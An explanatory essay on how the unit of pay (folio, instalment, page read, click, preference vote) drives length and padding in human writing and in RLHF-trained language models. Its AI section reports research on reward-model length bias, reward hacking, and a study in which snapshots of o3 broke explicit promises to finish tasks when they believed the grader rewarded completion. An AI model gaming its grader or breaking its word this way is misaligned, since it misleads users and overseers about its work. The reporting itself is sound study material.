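# How the unit of pay shapes length and padding, in human writing and in AI output

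## What a unit of pay is, and how a language model is rewarded

A unit of pay is the countable thing on which a reward depends, such as a word, a page read, a click or a minute watched. The choice of unit affects what people produce. A writer paid by the word has a reason to write more words even when the subject doesn't need them, and one paid by the click has a reason to pick subjects that draw clicks. The same job can be paid in different units. *Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) studied a Kenyan news site that paid some freelancers by the article and others by the click.

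Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show a comparable effect. The unit here is the preference vote, in which someone compares two answers and picks the better one. Developers train the models partly on these votes, and the models often write longer answers afterwards because longer answers tend to score better with the software that predicts the votes. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this tendency on three sets of preference data.

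### Length, verbosity and padding

Length is a count of words or other pieces of text, and a long text may need every word. Verbosity means using more words than the content needs. Padding is material that adds length but little or no information. Suppose someone asks when the library closes on Saturday. A short answer is "The library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturday", which has eight words. Each of the following rewrites has 21.

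| Rewrite | Text |
|---|---|
| Longer, with more information | The library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturday, but the reading room closes at 4:30 and the car park at 6. |
| Verbose | On the day of Saturday, the time at which the library will close its doors to the public is 5 p.m. |
| Padded | Great question! Opening hours are useful to know. The library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturday. I hope that this helps. |

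A client paying by the word would owe the same for all three, though only the rewrite with the extra closing times tells the reader anything new. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) defines a response as verbose if and only if fewer tokens could carry the same meaning. Padding is one kind of verbosity under this definition, and an editor can delete it and keep a good sentence, whereas the roundabout version needs rewriting. *ConCISE* (2025) defines conciseness as using the fewest words without losing accuracy, and proposes a metric that relies on both summarizing an answer and removing words from it.

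Under this definition, an answer that includes the car park's hours is not verbose, because cutting them would change the meaning. But a visitor who arrives on foot has no use for them, so whether extra information justifies extra length depends on the reader and cannot be determined from a word count. Singhal and colleagues note that length may be legitimate to reward if it brings more information. "Length bias" therefore means a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. A correlation between length and score does not establish this bias unless content is held fixed in some way.

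### When only part of a job earns pay

Economics has a standard explanation for why a writer would let the content suffer for the sake of the count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker whose job has several parts, some easier to measure than others. Most earlier models treated effort as a single quantity, so incentive pay only had to make people work harder without exposing them to too much risk. When a job has several parts, pay also affects how workers divide their attention among them. If an employer can count output but can't judge its quality, a piece rate may increase output at the expense of quality. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores similarly argued that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

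A small invented example shows the mechanism. A writer has ten hours for an article and divides them between research and drafting, and each hour of drafting yields 500 words. The article is worth $20 to the publisher for every research hour multiplied by every drafting hour, so an article with no research is worthless, as is one with no words. The writer also takes some pride in good work, equivalent to half of what the article is worth to the publisher. With R hours of research, the writer's total gain is

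(10 − R) × (500 × rate per word + 10 × R).

The writer picks the R that makes this largest.

| Rate per word | Research hours | Words | Worth to the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed fee) | 5 | 2,500 | $500 |
| 10 cents | 2.5 | 3,750 | $375 |
| 20 cents | 0 | 5,000 | $0 |

At 10 cents a word, the publisher pays $375 for an article that is longer than the one a fixed fee would have bought but worth $125 less. At 20 cents, the writer does no research. The writer works ten hours in every case, but the word rate increases the pay lost for each hour spent on research.

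Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a stronger conclusion in a more general setting. If two tasks are equally tiring, a worker will do both only if an extra hour on either brings the same return. A task that nobody can measure brings no extra pay, so any bonus for the measured task would draw all the effort to it. They prove that when the unmeasured task is essential to the job's value, a fixed wage is the best of the linear contracts they consider, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. If people won't, the employer may get very little for a fixed wage.

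Under this theory, employers can still use piece rates if they can check quality, and factories that pay by the piece often do check carefully. Employers can also split a job so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that their model helps explain why a publication might pay a freelancer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. Independent contractors keep the assets they build up, while an employee's work builds the employer's assets. A freelance writer's relevant asset is presumably a reputation, which heavy padding would damage.

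### From preference votes to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the main method for training language models on people's preferences. A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, often words or parts of words. At each point in an answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to the tokens in it. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a given prompt.

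The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer questions by imitating good examples. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern, used about 10,000 of them. Next, developers collect preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, the answer a person chose and the one they rejected, and use them to train a reward model. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small added layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

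The link between votes and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

When two answers have equal scores, the votes split evenly. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring answer gets about 73% of the votes, and with a two-point lead it gets about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of their probability over all the pairs.

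Only the difference between two scores affects the formula. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no predictions, so the scores have no natural zero. The votes also don't record why people preferred an answer. If people chose the longer of two answers because it was more complete, a reward model that gives credit for completeness and one that gives credit for length may fit the data about equally well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general identification problem, in which preference data can leave a spurious feature indistinguishable from a relevant one.

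In the reinforcement learning step the policy does not simply chase the highest score. The training objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's current probability to its probability at the start. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into strange text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the reward model scores such text unreliably.

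This objective has an exact optimum, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as follows for a prompt x and an answer y:

optimal probability of y = (starting probability of y) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers to x add up to one. The optimum thus reweights the answers the starting model could already give. Suppose that for some prompt the starting model gives a plain answer 80% of the time and a padded one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the padded one one point higher.

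| β | Share of padded answers at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 93% |

A one-point lead corresponds to 73% of votes, so more than a quarter of the voters would have preferred the plain answer. At a β of 0.25, the model would hardly ever give it. In general, a β below 1 turns a moderate preference among voters into a more consistent one in the model. Developers often set β far lower than in this table. Singhal and colleagues, for example, used 0.04 in their standard runs. However, actual training stops after a limited number of steps and may not reach the optimum. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so the value of β means little by itself.

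In standard RLHF, the reward model scores the finished answer as a whole, however many tokens it contains. The procedure has no per-word reward, so an extra paragraph helps the model only if it raises the score.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula lets developers train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

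RLHF is now only one part of the training a model receives after its initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert discusses it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the unit of pay is a correct answer. This method suits subjects such as mathematics, where software can check the result.

### Where the comparison with pay stops

Researchers have applied the multitask argument to AI for some years. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car. A designer can reasonably reward fast arrival without speeding or crashing, but will struggle to reward making room for other drivers, and training the car hard on the measurable part may make it worse at making room. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, formalize the analogy. In their model, a system's behavior reflects a mixture of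 what the evaluation rewards and what the designer values, and any aspect of quality that the evaluation omits receives too little effort. Excess length is one of their examples, but it fits somewhat awkwardly because the model assumes the designer places at least some value on every aspect of quality, and padding has almost no value.

A language model, however, receives no money. Its reward is a number used to adjust the model's parameters so that some answers become more probable. If padded answers scored higher during training, they become more common afterwards, even if the model wants nothing and does not understand the reward. Wang and Huang accept this and claim only that systems behave "as if" they were maximizing such a mixture.

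Recent evidence suggests that some models do come to track what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, then trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader (the automated process that scores a model's output) that rewards finishing the task, and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then did a coding task that forced a choice between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the work. Copies of a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% when the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

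A model's beliefs about its grader can drive its behavior, and in this run their influence grew with training. The experiment concerned promises and coding, but did not test whether models lengthen answers for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to vary with the setting. They suggest that a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training, but rely on simpler habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat. Those habits would be enough to produce padding without any reasoning about graders.

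The comparison is also inexact about what extra length takes away from. The writer in the example gives up an hour of research for every extra hour of drafting. A language model has no working day, and a longer answer can hold more facts as well as more filler. The closest equivalent to the writer's ten hours is probably the KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from the starting model. If adding length raises the reward with the least movement, training can use much of the movement the penalty allows on length and leave less for improvements in accuracy.

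A unit of pay can affect AI output in three places. In training, it is the score that the reward model gives to an answer. In public rankings, it is a vote. Users of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, compare the answers of two anonymous models, and a developer whose reputation depends on the ranking has a motive to produce the kind of answers that win votes. On the customer's bill, it is usually the token, and a company that charges by the token earns more from a padded answer than from a plain one.

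## Payment by length: English deeds, serial novels and Kindle Unlimited

Long before companies billed by the token, solicitors in England and Ireland billed by the folio, a fixed number of words regardless of paper size. The *Solicitors' Remuneration General Order, 1970*, in the Irish Statute Book, sets a folio at 72 words. A solicitor who drafted a deed, the document that transfers land or grants a lease, charged a set amount for each folio.

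In 1865 the Lord Chancellor, the minister in charge of the courts, complained in the House of Lords that a solicitor "is paid by the yard". He blamed this for much of the wordiness and repetition in legal documents, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. Ten years earlier, Lord Lyndhurst, a former Lord Chancellor, had said that a solicitor who took great pains over a deed and cut it to half its length would lose half the fee. *A Needle of Sense in a Haystack of Law*, an 1858 article from the magazine that Charles Dickens edited, quotes his speech (Dickens Journals Online).

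### Why deeds ran long

In 1843 Lord Campbell read the House of Lords a sample of the wording he hoped to make unnecessary, which Hansard prints in full. After conveying a piece of ground, the deed listed the houses, outhouses, barns, dovecotes, hedges, ditches and mounds that came with it, along with much else, in a passage of 124 words, or more than a folio and a half. Campbell also held up a piece of parchment about the size of a bank note and said that in the reign of Edward I a deed no longer than that could convey the largest estate.

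Solicitors could charge for an extra folio at several points. Where the Irish rates of 1970 priced work by the folio, the solicitor who drafted a deed received 34p a folio, plus 11p for engrossing it (writing out the final copy). The solicitor on the other side could charge 17p a folio for reading the draft. Both therefore gained from a long document, and the second solicitor, who was best placed to object to padding, had a reason not to.

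Campbell described the stamp duty on deeds as a tax on "the mere use of words", so a longer deed could mean more tax as well as a higher fee. The Spectator's *Law Reform* (August 1845) adds that later deeds for the same land repeated the earlier ones word for word, and that the papers in any lawsuit quoted them all again. Solicitors could therefore charge for the same padded clause long after it was first written.

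Paying by the same unit did little harm when the work was copying. In 1910 the Registry of Deeds in Dublin paid its temporary clerks 1½d. for each folio of 72 words they transcribed, according to a Treasury answer in Hansard (1910). A clerk copying a finished document cannot change its length, so the only way to earn more is to copy faster. A solicitor drafting a new deed, however, chooses how many words to write and so has some control over the fee.

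Pay was not the only cause of long deeds. According to the Spectator's article, conveyancers, the lawyers who handle transfers of land, began to multiply words because they lacked knowledge or did not trust their own judgment, and payment by length then made the habit worse. The 1858 article in Dickens's magazine makes the same point through satire. Its fictional solicitor, Mr. Tapes, is on the 71st folio of a deed for a cow-shed, which puts him past 5,000 words. He admires a new book of short forms but won't use them until Parliament approves them, because a court might doubt a deed that lacked the familiar wording. The example doesn't show how long real deeds were, but the worry was reasonable. A short form that failed could lose the client the land, whereas a long one only cost the client money. Fees and caution both made deeds longer, so we can't tell from their wordiness alone how much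 of it the fees caused.

### Statutes against length

Parliament's first remedy, the *Leases Act, 1845* (Irish Statute Book), dealt with both causes of long deeds. Its schedule pairs short clauses with long ones and gives each pair the same legal effect. A tenant's promise "and to repair" stands for 80 words about chimney pieces, cisterns, pumps, locks and keys. A cautious solicitor could previously argue that the long list protected the landlord, but the Act made it verbose in the strict sense, because three words could now carry the same meaning. Section 3 dealt with the fee by requiring taxing officers, who reviewed disputed solicitors' bills, to consider the skill, labour and responsibility involved in any deed under the Act and ignore its length.

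By The Spectator's count, the new short clauses could reduce 191 lines to 16 in a companion Act on sales of land (a 92% cut) and 114 lines to 19 in the lease (83%). The count compares the printed forms with one another, so it doesn't measure how much shorter deeds became in practice.

Solicitors made little use of either Act, according to *Law Costs*, an April 1854 article in The Spectator. The short forms were optional, and the choice lay with solicitors, who stood to lose money by using them. A solicitor who used them came under the new fee rule, while one who kept the old wording could still charge for every folio. The article reports that length was still the only criterion for paying for deeds nine years later. In an 1857 debate recorded in Hansard, Earl Fitzwilliam suggested declaring the old form illegal so that people would have to adopt the new one.

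Scotland may be a counterexample. A letter of May 1846 in The Spectator's *Short Deeds* describes an Act that let a few lines replace a mortgage document of ten or fifteen pages. The short form was optional here too, and it cut the charges on one loan of £11,000 by about £20. Yet the keeper of the Scottish register told the correspondent that he knew of no one who had used the old form since. This is a secondhand report of the keeper's recollection, made only a few months after the Act passed. If it is right, the loss of fees did not always prevent the use of short forms. The Act also abolished a ceremony in which the parties travelled to the mortgaged land, which may have helped the new form catch on.

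Reformers still had to propose a replacement for payment by the folio. A conveyancer wrote to The Spectator in the same month that nobody could judge the skill behind a deed without reading the property's whole title (the record of its ownership) and retracing each step the lawyer took to clear it. The taxing officer would not do that, the conveyancer argued, so the price would come to depend on the property's value. The Spectator replied that an experienced lawyer could estimate skill well enough without repeating the work. It added that the property's value would be only one consideration, and that Scotland and France already took it into account.

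Later legislation bears out much of the conveyancer's prediction. Section 65 of the *Record of Title Act (Ireland) 1865* allowed judges to set a scale of fees for land on a new official record. The scale had to reflect skill, trouble and "the amount of property affected", but not the length of the documents. By 1970 the Irish rules set the solicitor's fee for most ordinary sales as a percentage of the price. The seller's solicitor earned £125 on a property worth £5,000, however long the deed was. A percentage fee gives solicitors no reason to pad, but it doesn't pay for skill either, since a difficult title to a cheap field earns them less than a simple title to an expensive house.

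The general reform came with the Irish Statute Book's *Solicitors Remuneration Act, 1881*. Section 4 allowed orders under the Act to prescribe a percentage, a lump sum, or a fixed sum for each document "without regard to length", but it did not require this and also allowed payment "in any other mode". In Northern Ireland, the *General Order Under Section Two of the Solicitors' Remuneration Act, 1881* (1955) still set a charge of six shillings a folio for drafting deeds outside the percentage scale. The Irish order of 1970, which set the 34p rate, was also made under the 1881 Act, so solicitors were still charging by the folio nearly ninety years after it passed. Both orders reduced the effect of length on pay by setting a separate fee for instructions that reflected complexity and value, and by letting the taxing master reduce the folio charges for special reasons.

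Section 56 of the Solicitors Act 1974, which covers orders on pay for non-contentious business (work outside the courts), still uses the phrase "without regard to length" twice. Section 57 now also lets a solicitor and client agree on an hourly rate. Hours are as easy to count and to inflate as folios, but if the client later disputes the charge, an official may ask how many hours the solicitor worked and whether the number was excessive.

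None of these statutes, speeches and articles measured whether deeds became shorter. The closest to a measurement is in a petition that Lord Brougham described to the House of Lords in 1857. The petitioner, a Mr. Fawcette, had been steward of one of the largest manors in England for thirty years. Nearly all of its 400 or 500 holdings had changed hands in that time, by a deed that averaged 190 words and at a cost of seven shillings, and no dispute over boundaries arose. A deed of fewer than three folios could therefore be enough, at least where a manor book already identified each holding by number. But the figure covers only one manor and is not compared with an earlier period.

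A comparison of deed lengths before and after 1881 would be hard to interpret. Hansard records that the House of Lords gave the solicitors' pay bill and a Conveyancing and Law of Property Bill their second readings on the same evening, so if deeds shortened afterwards, the cause could be the change in pay, the change in property law, or both. The legal record is good evidence that well-informed people, including judges with nothing to gain, thought payment by the folio lengthened deeds, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much.

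### Dickens's monthly parts

Dickens is often mistakenly cited as the standard example of a writer who padded for money. The Victorian Web quotes Robert Patten's 1978 study *Charles Dickens and His Publishers*, which says schoolchildren in Britain and America had been taught for a century that the novels are long because publishers paid by the word or the line. Ingram (2015), in *Amazon’s new way of paying authors makes sense, and here’s why*, still repeats the claim, attributing it to Amazon's supporters.

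Dickens's publishers paid him by the instalment, and each instalment had 32 pages of text. According to The Dickens Project's *Was Dickens Really Paid By The Word?*, *The Pickwick Papers* set the pattern in 1836 and 1837, and most of his later novels followed it. Each novel appeared in 20 parts over 19 months, with a double issue in the last month. A part cost a shilling, so a whole novel cost 20 shillings, when a book normally cost 31 shillings and sixpence.

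This arrangement sets a monthly quota of 32 pages. A writer with 28 pages of story has a reason to add four, while one with 36 has a reason to cut four, because the extra pages would earn nothing and would not fit. A solicitor charging by the folio could always earn more by adding length, since every folio earned the same fee. YouTube's ten-minute threshold for extra advertisements later gave video makers a similar reason to reach a set length.

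Some literary critics have accused Dickens of padding to fill the quota. Patten describes a more sophisticated version of the myth, in which Dickens put scraps of older, discarded tales into the early novels to meet deadlines or hide a lack of invention. A quota could tempt a writer to do this, but that does not prove Dickens did.

Payment by instalment does help explain why the novels are long. Twenty parts of 32 pages came to 640 pages and brought twenty payments. A novel in ten parts would presumably have earned about half as much. But Dickens and his publishers settled on the format as a whole, and within it he could not raise his income by using longer phrases.

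### Chinese web novels

Chinese web fiction comes much closer to the way people imagine Dickens was paid. In 2003, Qidian, one of the largest platforms, began charging its paying members two cents per 1,000 words, according to The China Project, a news site about China. Other platforms copied the idea. *Redefining Relations Between Creators and Audiences in the Digital Age* (Feng and Literat, 2017) reports that sites generally pay authors by the number of characters they write, and that Qidian's model gave authors 50% to 70% of what their readers paid.

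These serials have no fixed number of parts, so an author can continue as long as people keep reading. Feng and Literat note that between 2002 and 2010 the texts grew from thousands of characters to millions. By 2022 the longest novel on Qidian had passed 41 million characters, and its author was still adding to it daily. A Chinese translation of *War and Peace* has 1.25 million characters, so the web novel was about 33 times as long.

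The China Project profiled an author who goes by Jue. He could earn 15,000 yuan a month (about $2,200) as long as he wrote 10,000 words a day, which is 50 yuan per 1,000 words over a 30-day month. If he stops writing, his income falls and eventually ends, so he has to write extra chapters in advance to take a weekend off. He and his friends race online to see who can write fastest. On a good day he finishes his 10,000 words in two and a half hours.

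In a setting like this, the multitask model predicts that writers will neglect whatever isn't counted. The journalist Megan Walsh, quoted by The China Project, similarly blames the genre's thin characters and lack of moral maturity on the speed at which authors write. But pay also depends on popularity, which affects the rate per character. Feng and Literat cite top authors who earned more than 1,000 yuan per 1,000 characters, at least twenty times Jue's rate. At the other end, a contracted writer on another platform made enough each month to buy two milk teas. Readers can also stop paying at any chapter, which a solicitor's client could not do halfway through a deed.

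Readers may want the length as well. Jue compares a long serial to a set of collectible cards that a reader feels driven to complete, and readers leave angry comments when a daily chapter fails to appear. If people enjoy following a story for years, some of those 41 million characters are what they pay for rather than padding. Fantasy serials also became the most popular genre while payment by length was spreading, and a website has no printing costs to limit a book's length. The China Project attributes the length of the novels to how authors are paid, and the timing fits, but neither it nor Feng and Literat compare authors on different pay schemes.

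### Kindle Unlimited before and after July 2015

Amazon changed the unit of pay for a large group of authors on a single day, which allows something closer to a comparison. Subscribers to its Kindle Unlimited service pay $9.99 a month to borrow as many e-books as they like. Most of the books come from self-published authors, who agree to sell their e-books only through Amazon. Each month Amazon divides a pool of money among these authors.

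At first, Amazon divided the Kindle Unlimited royalty pool by the number of borrows. Once a reader had read 10% of a book, the author earned a fee, which was the same for a short story as for a 500-page novel. Authors Guild's *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1* puts the fee at between $1.33 and $1.40 in the months before the change. From July 1, 2015, Amazon divided the pool by the number of pages that subscribers read.

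Amazon's announcement, which Ingram quotes, used round numbers to illustrate the new rule, dividing a pool of $10 million by 100 million pages to get 10 cents a page. Actual rates were far lower. Axios' *What we’re reading*, a 2018 summary of an investigation by Sarah Jeong of The Verge, reports that a 3,000-page book could earn about $14, a little under half a cent a page. The table uses that rate for the new rule and the 2015 fee for the old one. The two figures come from different years, so the comparison is approximate.

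| What one subscriber borrows and reads | Flat fee per borrow | Payment per page |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-page book, to the end | $1.33–$1.40 | $0.14 |
| A 300-page book, to the end | $1.33–$1.40 | $1.40 |
| A 300-page book, halfway | $1.33–$1.40 | $0.70 |
| A 300-page book, only the first 20 pages | Nothing | $0.09 |
| The same 300 pages as ten separate books, all to the end | $13.30–$14.00 | $1.40 |
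| A 3,000-page book, every page counted as read | $1.33–$1.40 | $14.00 |

Under the flat fee, an author could make about ten times as much from a 300-page novel by cutting it into ten parts. The 10% condition also made each fee easier to earn, because a reader had to reach only page 3 of each part, rather than page 30 of the whole novel, before the author was paid. The Authors Guild, a professional association for American writers, reports that some authors flooded the service with excerpts and short works and even published books chapter by chapter. The novelist Chuck Wendig, whom Ingram quotes, welcomed the change because it stopped rewarding writers for breaking up full-length novels.

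Payment by the page removed the gain from splitting a book, since ten parts now earned the same as the whole. It also cut the income of writers who had not split anything but whose books were short, because a complete picture book now earned the same as a novel excerpt of equal length. On these figures, a 30-page picture book lost about 90% of its fee, and the break-even length was near 300 pages. The Authors Guild warned at the time that poets and children's authors would suffer.

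Some observers expected the new rule to also discourage padding. Ingram reports the argument that many authors had padded their books to reach a conventional size, and that payment by pages read would stop this. The argument is sound up to a point, because a reader who gives up on a dull book at page 50 earns the author only 50 pages of pay, however long the book is. The Authors Guild was less sure of the rule's effects.

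Some authors, many of them in romance, then began what became known as book stuffing. They filled out their books with large type, wide spacing, ghostwritten stories and prepackaged material until they ran to thousands of pages. Under the new rule, the extra pages earned nothing unless they registered as read. If a subscriber read a 300-page novel and ignored the 2,700 pages after it, the author earned $1.40. To collect the other $12.60, the author needed the remaining pages to register as read, and Axios describes tricks for moving readers all the way through. As Jeong puts it, authors earned more "the more pages Amazon thinks have been read". Amazon could not observe reading, so it paid for pages recorded as read. The forecasts that padding would disappear had assumed that this record would match what people actually read.

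A single stuffed book could earn its author $14, more than the borrower had paid for the whole month. The money came from other authors, because the pool is fixed and extra pages lower the rate for everyone. In Amazon's illustration, another 10 million pages of stuffing would reduce the rate from 10 cents a page to about 9.1, and an author who had changed nothing would lose 9% of the month's income. Even authors who disliked stuffing could recover the loss only by adding pages too.

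The Kindle case is stronger evidence that people respond to the unit of pay than the deeds or the web novels. The readers, the platform and the kind of author stayed much the same, but splitting books was profitable under the flat fee and stuffing them was profitable under the page rate. A general taste for long books, or general dishonesty, would not explain that reversal. Zoe York, a romance author whom Jeong interviewed, said that the other major e-book stores did not have the problem, which fits, though it is one author's impression. Neither the Authors Guild nor Axios shows the scale of the effect by counting the split or stuffed books, or by giving the average length of a Kindle Unlimited book before and after July 2015. The incomes that Axios mentions, sometimes $1 million a year, belong to the most successful authors, who also relied on search tricks and aggressive marketing.

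Amazon acted against stuffing in 2018, after a trademark fight over the word "cocky" in romance titles had drawn outsiders' attention to these methods. It began requiring books to accurately reflect their contents, and said it would remove books that authors had deceptively stuffed with additional material. The rule still allows a long book with an honest description, so someone at Amazon has to judge whether the extra material is deceptive, much as the taxing officer had to judge the skill behind a deed.

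## Payment by click: an experiment in a Kenyan newsroom

A website that sells advertising earns money when someone opens a page, whether or not they read to the end, so some publishers pay writers by the pageview. Gawker Media, an American blog company, was an early example. It had paid $12 per post and $200 per feature, but in a December 2007 staff memo it complained that the $12 rate rewarded "mind-numbing frequency" and the $200 rate encouraged writers to pad good short items. From January 2008 it paid a monthly salary, plus a bonus for writers whose posts drew enough views. At $5 per 1,000 views, a writer with a $2,000 salary needed more than 400,000 views in a month to earn a bonus.

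Gawker conceded that view counts could overstate the value of "cheap items with superficial appeal". MediaShift (2008) predicted that writers would pander and sensationalize, and reported that Gawker had already cut the rate per view by 33%. The company later abolished the bonuses, then brought them back in 2009. For 2010 it tied them to each blog's number of unique American visitors, according to Adweek's *Gawker Values Uniques For 2010*. Advertising revenue rose and fell over the same years, so it is hard to tell from Gawker's history how the bonuses affected the writing.

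### Two contracts for the same work

Balbuzanov and colleagues tested this directly. The Kenyan site in their study bought national and local stories from freelancers, who chose their own topics and wrote as often as they liked. Editors checked each submission against a minimum standard, and the site paid 100 Kenyan shillings (about $0.96) for every article it published. In September 2017 the researchers randomly assigned 74 writers to payment by click and kept 72 on the fixed fee. Another 71 could choose between the two contracts. The arrangement lasted five months, and the writers did not know it was an experiment.

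Under the click contract, an article with fewer than 400 views earned nothing. Between 400 and 800 views, the rate was 125 shillings per 1,000 views, and views beyond 800 earned 12 shillings per 1,000.

| Views of one article | Fixed fee (shillings) | Payment by click (shillings) |
|---|---|---|
| 399 | 100 | 0 |
| 400 | 100 | 50 |
| 800 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 150 |
| 9,100 | 100 | 200 |

The site chose these rates so that average pay would stay the same if writers changed nothing. But the click contract was much riskier. On past traffic, 44% of articles would have earned less than the fixed fee and 27% would have earned nothing, while nearly 11% would have earned at least double. The view count was harder to fake than Amazon's count of pages read, because each internet address counted only once a day, so reloading a page did not add to it.

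### More views from fewer articles

The table gives the average for writers on the fixed fee and the estimated effect of switching to payment by click.

| Outcome | Fixed-fee average | Effect of payment by click |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | −0.46 (−74%) |
| Views per writer per day | 724 | +771 (+107%) |
| Earnings per writer per day | 62 shillings | −30 shillings (−49%) |
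| Views per article | 1,320 | +3,925 |
| Earnings per article | 100 shillings | +54 shillings |
| Preparation time per article | 31 minutes | +8 minutes |
| Share of articles about politics | 35% | +33 percentage points |
| Share of articles about national news | 38% | +19 percentage points |

The site benefited greatly from the change. On these averages, its spending on writers' pay per 1,000 views fell from about 85 shillings under the fixed fee to about 21 under payment by click. The writers did badly, partly because they published much less and partly because views beyond the first 800 paid little. Articles drew about four times as many views but earned their writers only about one and a half times as much.

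The increase in total views is the least certain of these results. It falls from 771 to 526 a day if the three most prolific writers are left out, and a different statistical model gives a similar figure with a margin of error that includes zero. The increase in views per article holds up in every check.

### Topic and tone instead of length

Writers seem to have attracted the extra views mainly by changing what they wrote about. Before the experiment, a political article drew about 60% more views than a non-political one with the same tone and geographical scope. Writers on the click contract nearly doubled their share of political articles, and their share of local news articles fell by 19 percentage points. The site aimed to provide local news, but neither contract paid extra for it, so the decline fits the multitask model.

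The tone changed too. Headlines contained 17% fewer positive words, though no more negative ones, and the body text became 58% more negative on a measure that subtracts negative words from positive ones and adjusts for length. The result for headlines holds in all the checks, and the result for body text holds in most of them. Balbuzanov and colleagues also report an 83% rise in toxicity, a software score for rude or hateful language, but the average score started close to zero and the rise is not statistically significant in two of the three checks.

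Editors rated the two groups' articles about the same for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, without knowing which contract each writer had. Payment by click therefore made the articles neither better nor worse by the editors' standards, despite the extra preparation time.

The site capped submissions at 500 words, which ruled out the kind of padding that Kindle authors used. The cap is probably not the whole explanation, because the average article had only 213 words and most writers had room to add more. Writers also earned the same per click for a short article as for a long one, and readers usually click before they can see the length. *Media and motivation* (Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström, 2019), an earlier version of the study, did measure length. Articles by click-paid writers were 48 words longer, on an average of 335 in that version's data, but the margin of error runs from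 about 40 words fewer to 140 more. The same version found no increase in clickbait headlines, but it relied on software trained on outlets such as BuzzFeed and The Economist, which may not recognize Kenyan clickbait.

### Why writers published less

Balbuzanov and colleagues attribute much of the fall in output to risk. In their model, a writer decides how many articles to write and how much effort to put into each one. Views depend partly on effort and partly on luck, and luck affects a writer's income only under payment by click. If both contracts pay the same on average for an article written with minimal effort, the model implies that

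articles under payment by click ÷ articles under the fixed fee = 1 + G/2 − r.

G is the proportional increase in an article's views that comes from extra effort. The formula counts only half of G because the other half compensates the writer for that effort. The cost of risk, r, rises with how much the writer dislikes risk and how unpredictable views are. If the formula gives a negative number, the writer stops writing.

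Suppose extra effort doubles an article's views, so G is 1. The table shows what happens to three invented writers who differ only in their dislike of risk.

| Cost of risk (r) | Articles, compared with the fixed fee | Total views, compared with the fixed fee | Contract the writer prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150% | 300% | Payment by click |
| 0.75 | 75% | 150% | Fixed fee |
| 1.25 | 25% | 50% | Fixed fee |

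Balbuzanov and colleagues think most of the Kenyan writers resembled the one in the middle row, who is worse off under payment by click but brings the site more views.

Several results fit this account. Before the experiment, 127 of the writers had rated their willingness to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10. Payment by click sharply reduced the output of the more cautious writers and had little effect on the others, while views per article rose by similar amounts in both groups, as the model predicts. Views were also very hard to forecast. Writers on the fixed fee were off by about 6,200 views per article on average, several times what a typical article received.

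Only 31% of the writers who could choose took payment by click. Many who had drawn large audiences in the past kept the fixed fee, so they were either very cautious or chose poorly. As a whole, the writers who could choose published fewer articles than the fixed-fee group and brought in no more views.

Extra work per article explains less of the decline. If writers had worked the same total hours but spent 25% longer on each article, output would have fallen by 20%, not 74%. The 2019 version reports that time per article rose by only about one minute, which was not statistically significant. Some writers may also have given up because they could not attract enough clicks, whatever their attitude to risk.

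### A contested election

Kenya held a presidential election in August 2017, less than a month before the contracts changed. The Supreme Court annulled the result and ordered a new vote for October. Interest in politics was therefore unusually high when the experiment began, and the site's traffic fell after the second vote. A simple comparison of articles before and after the change would have mixed the effects of the contract and the election.

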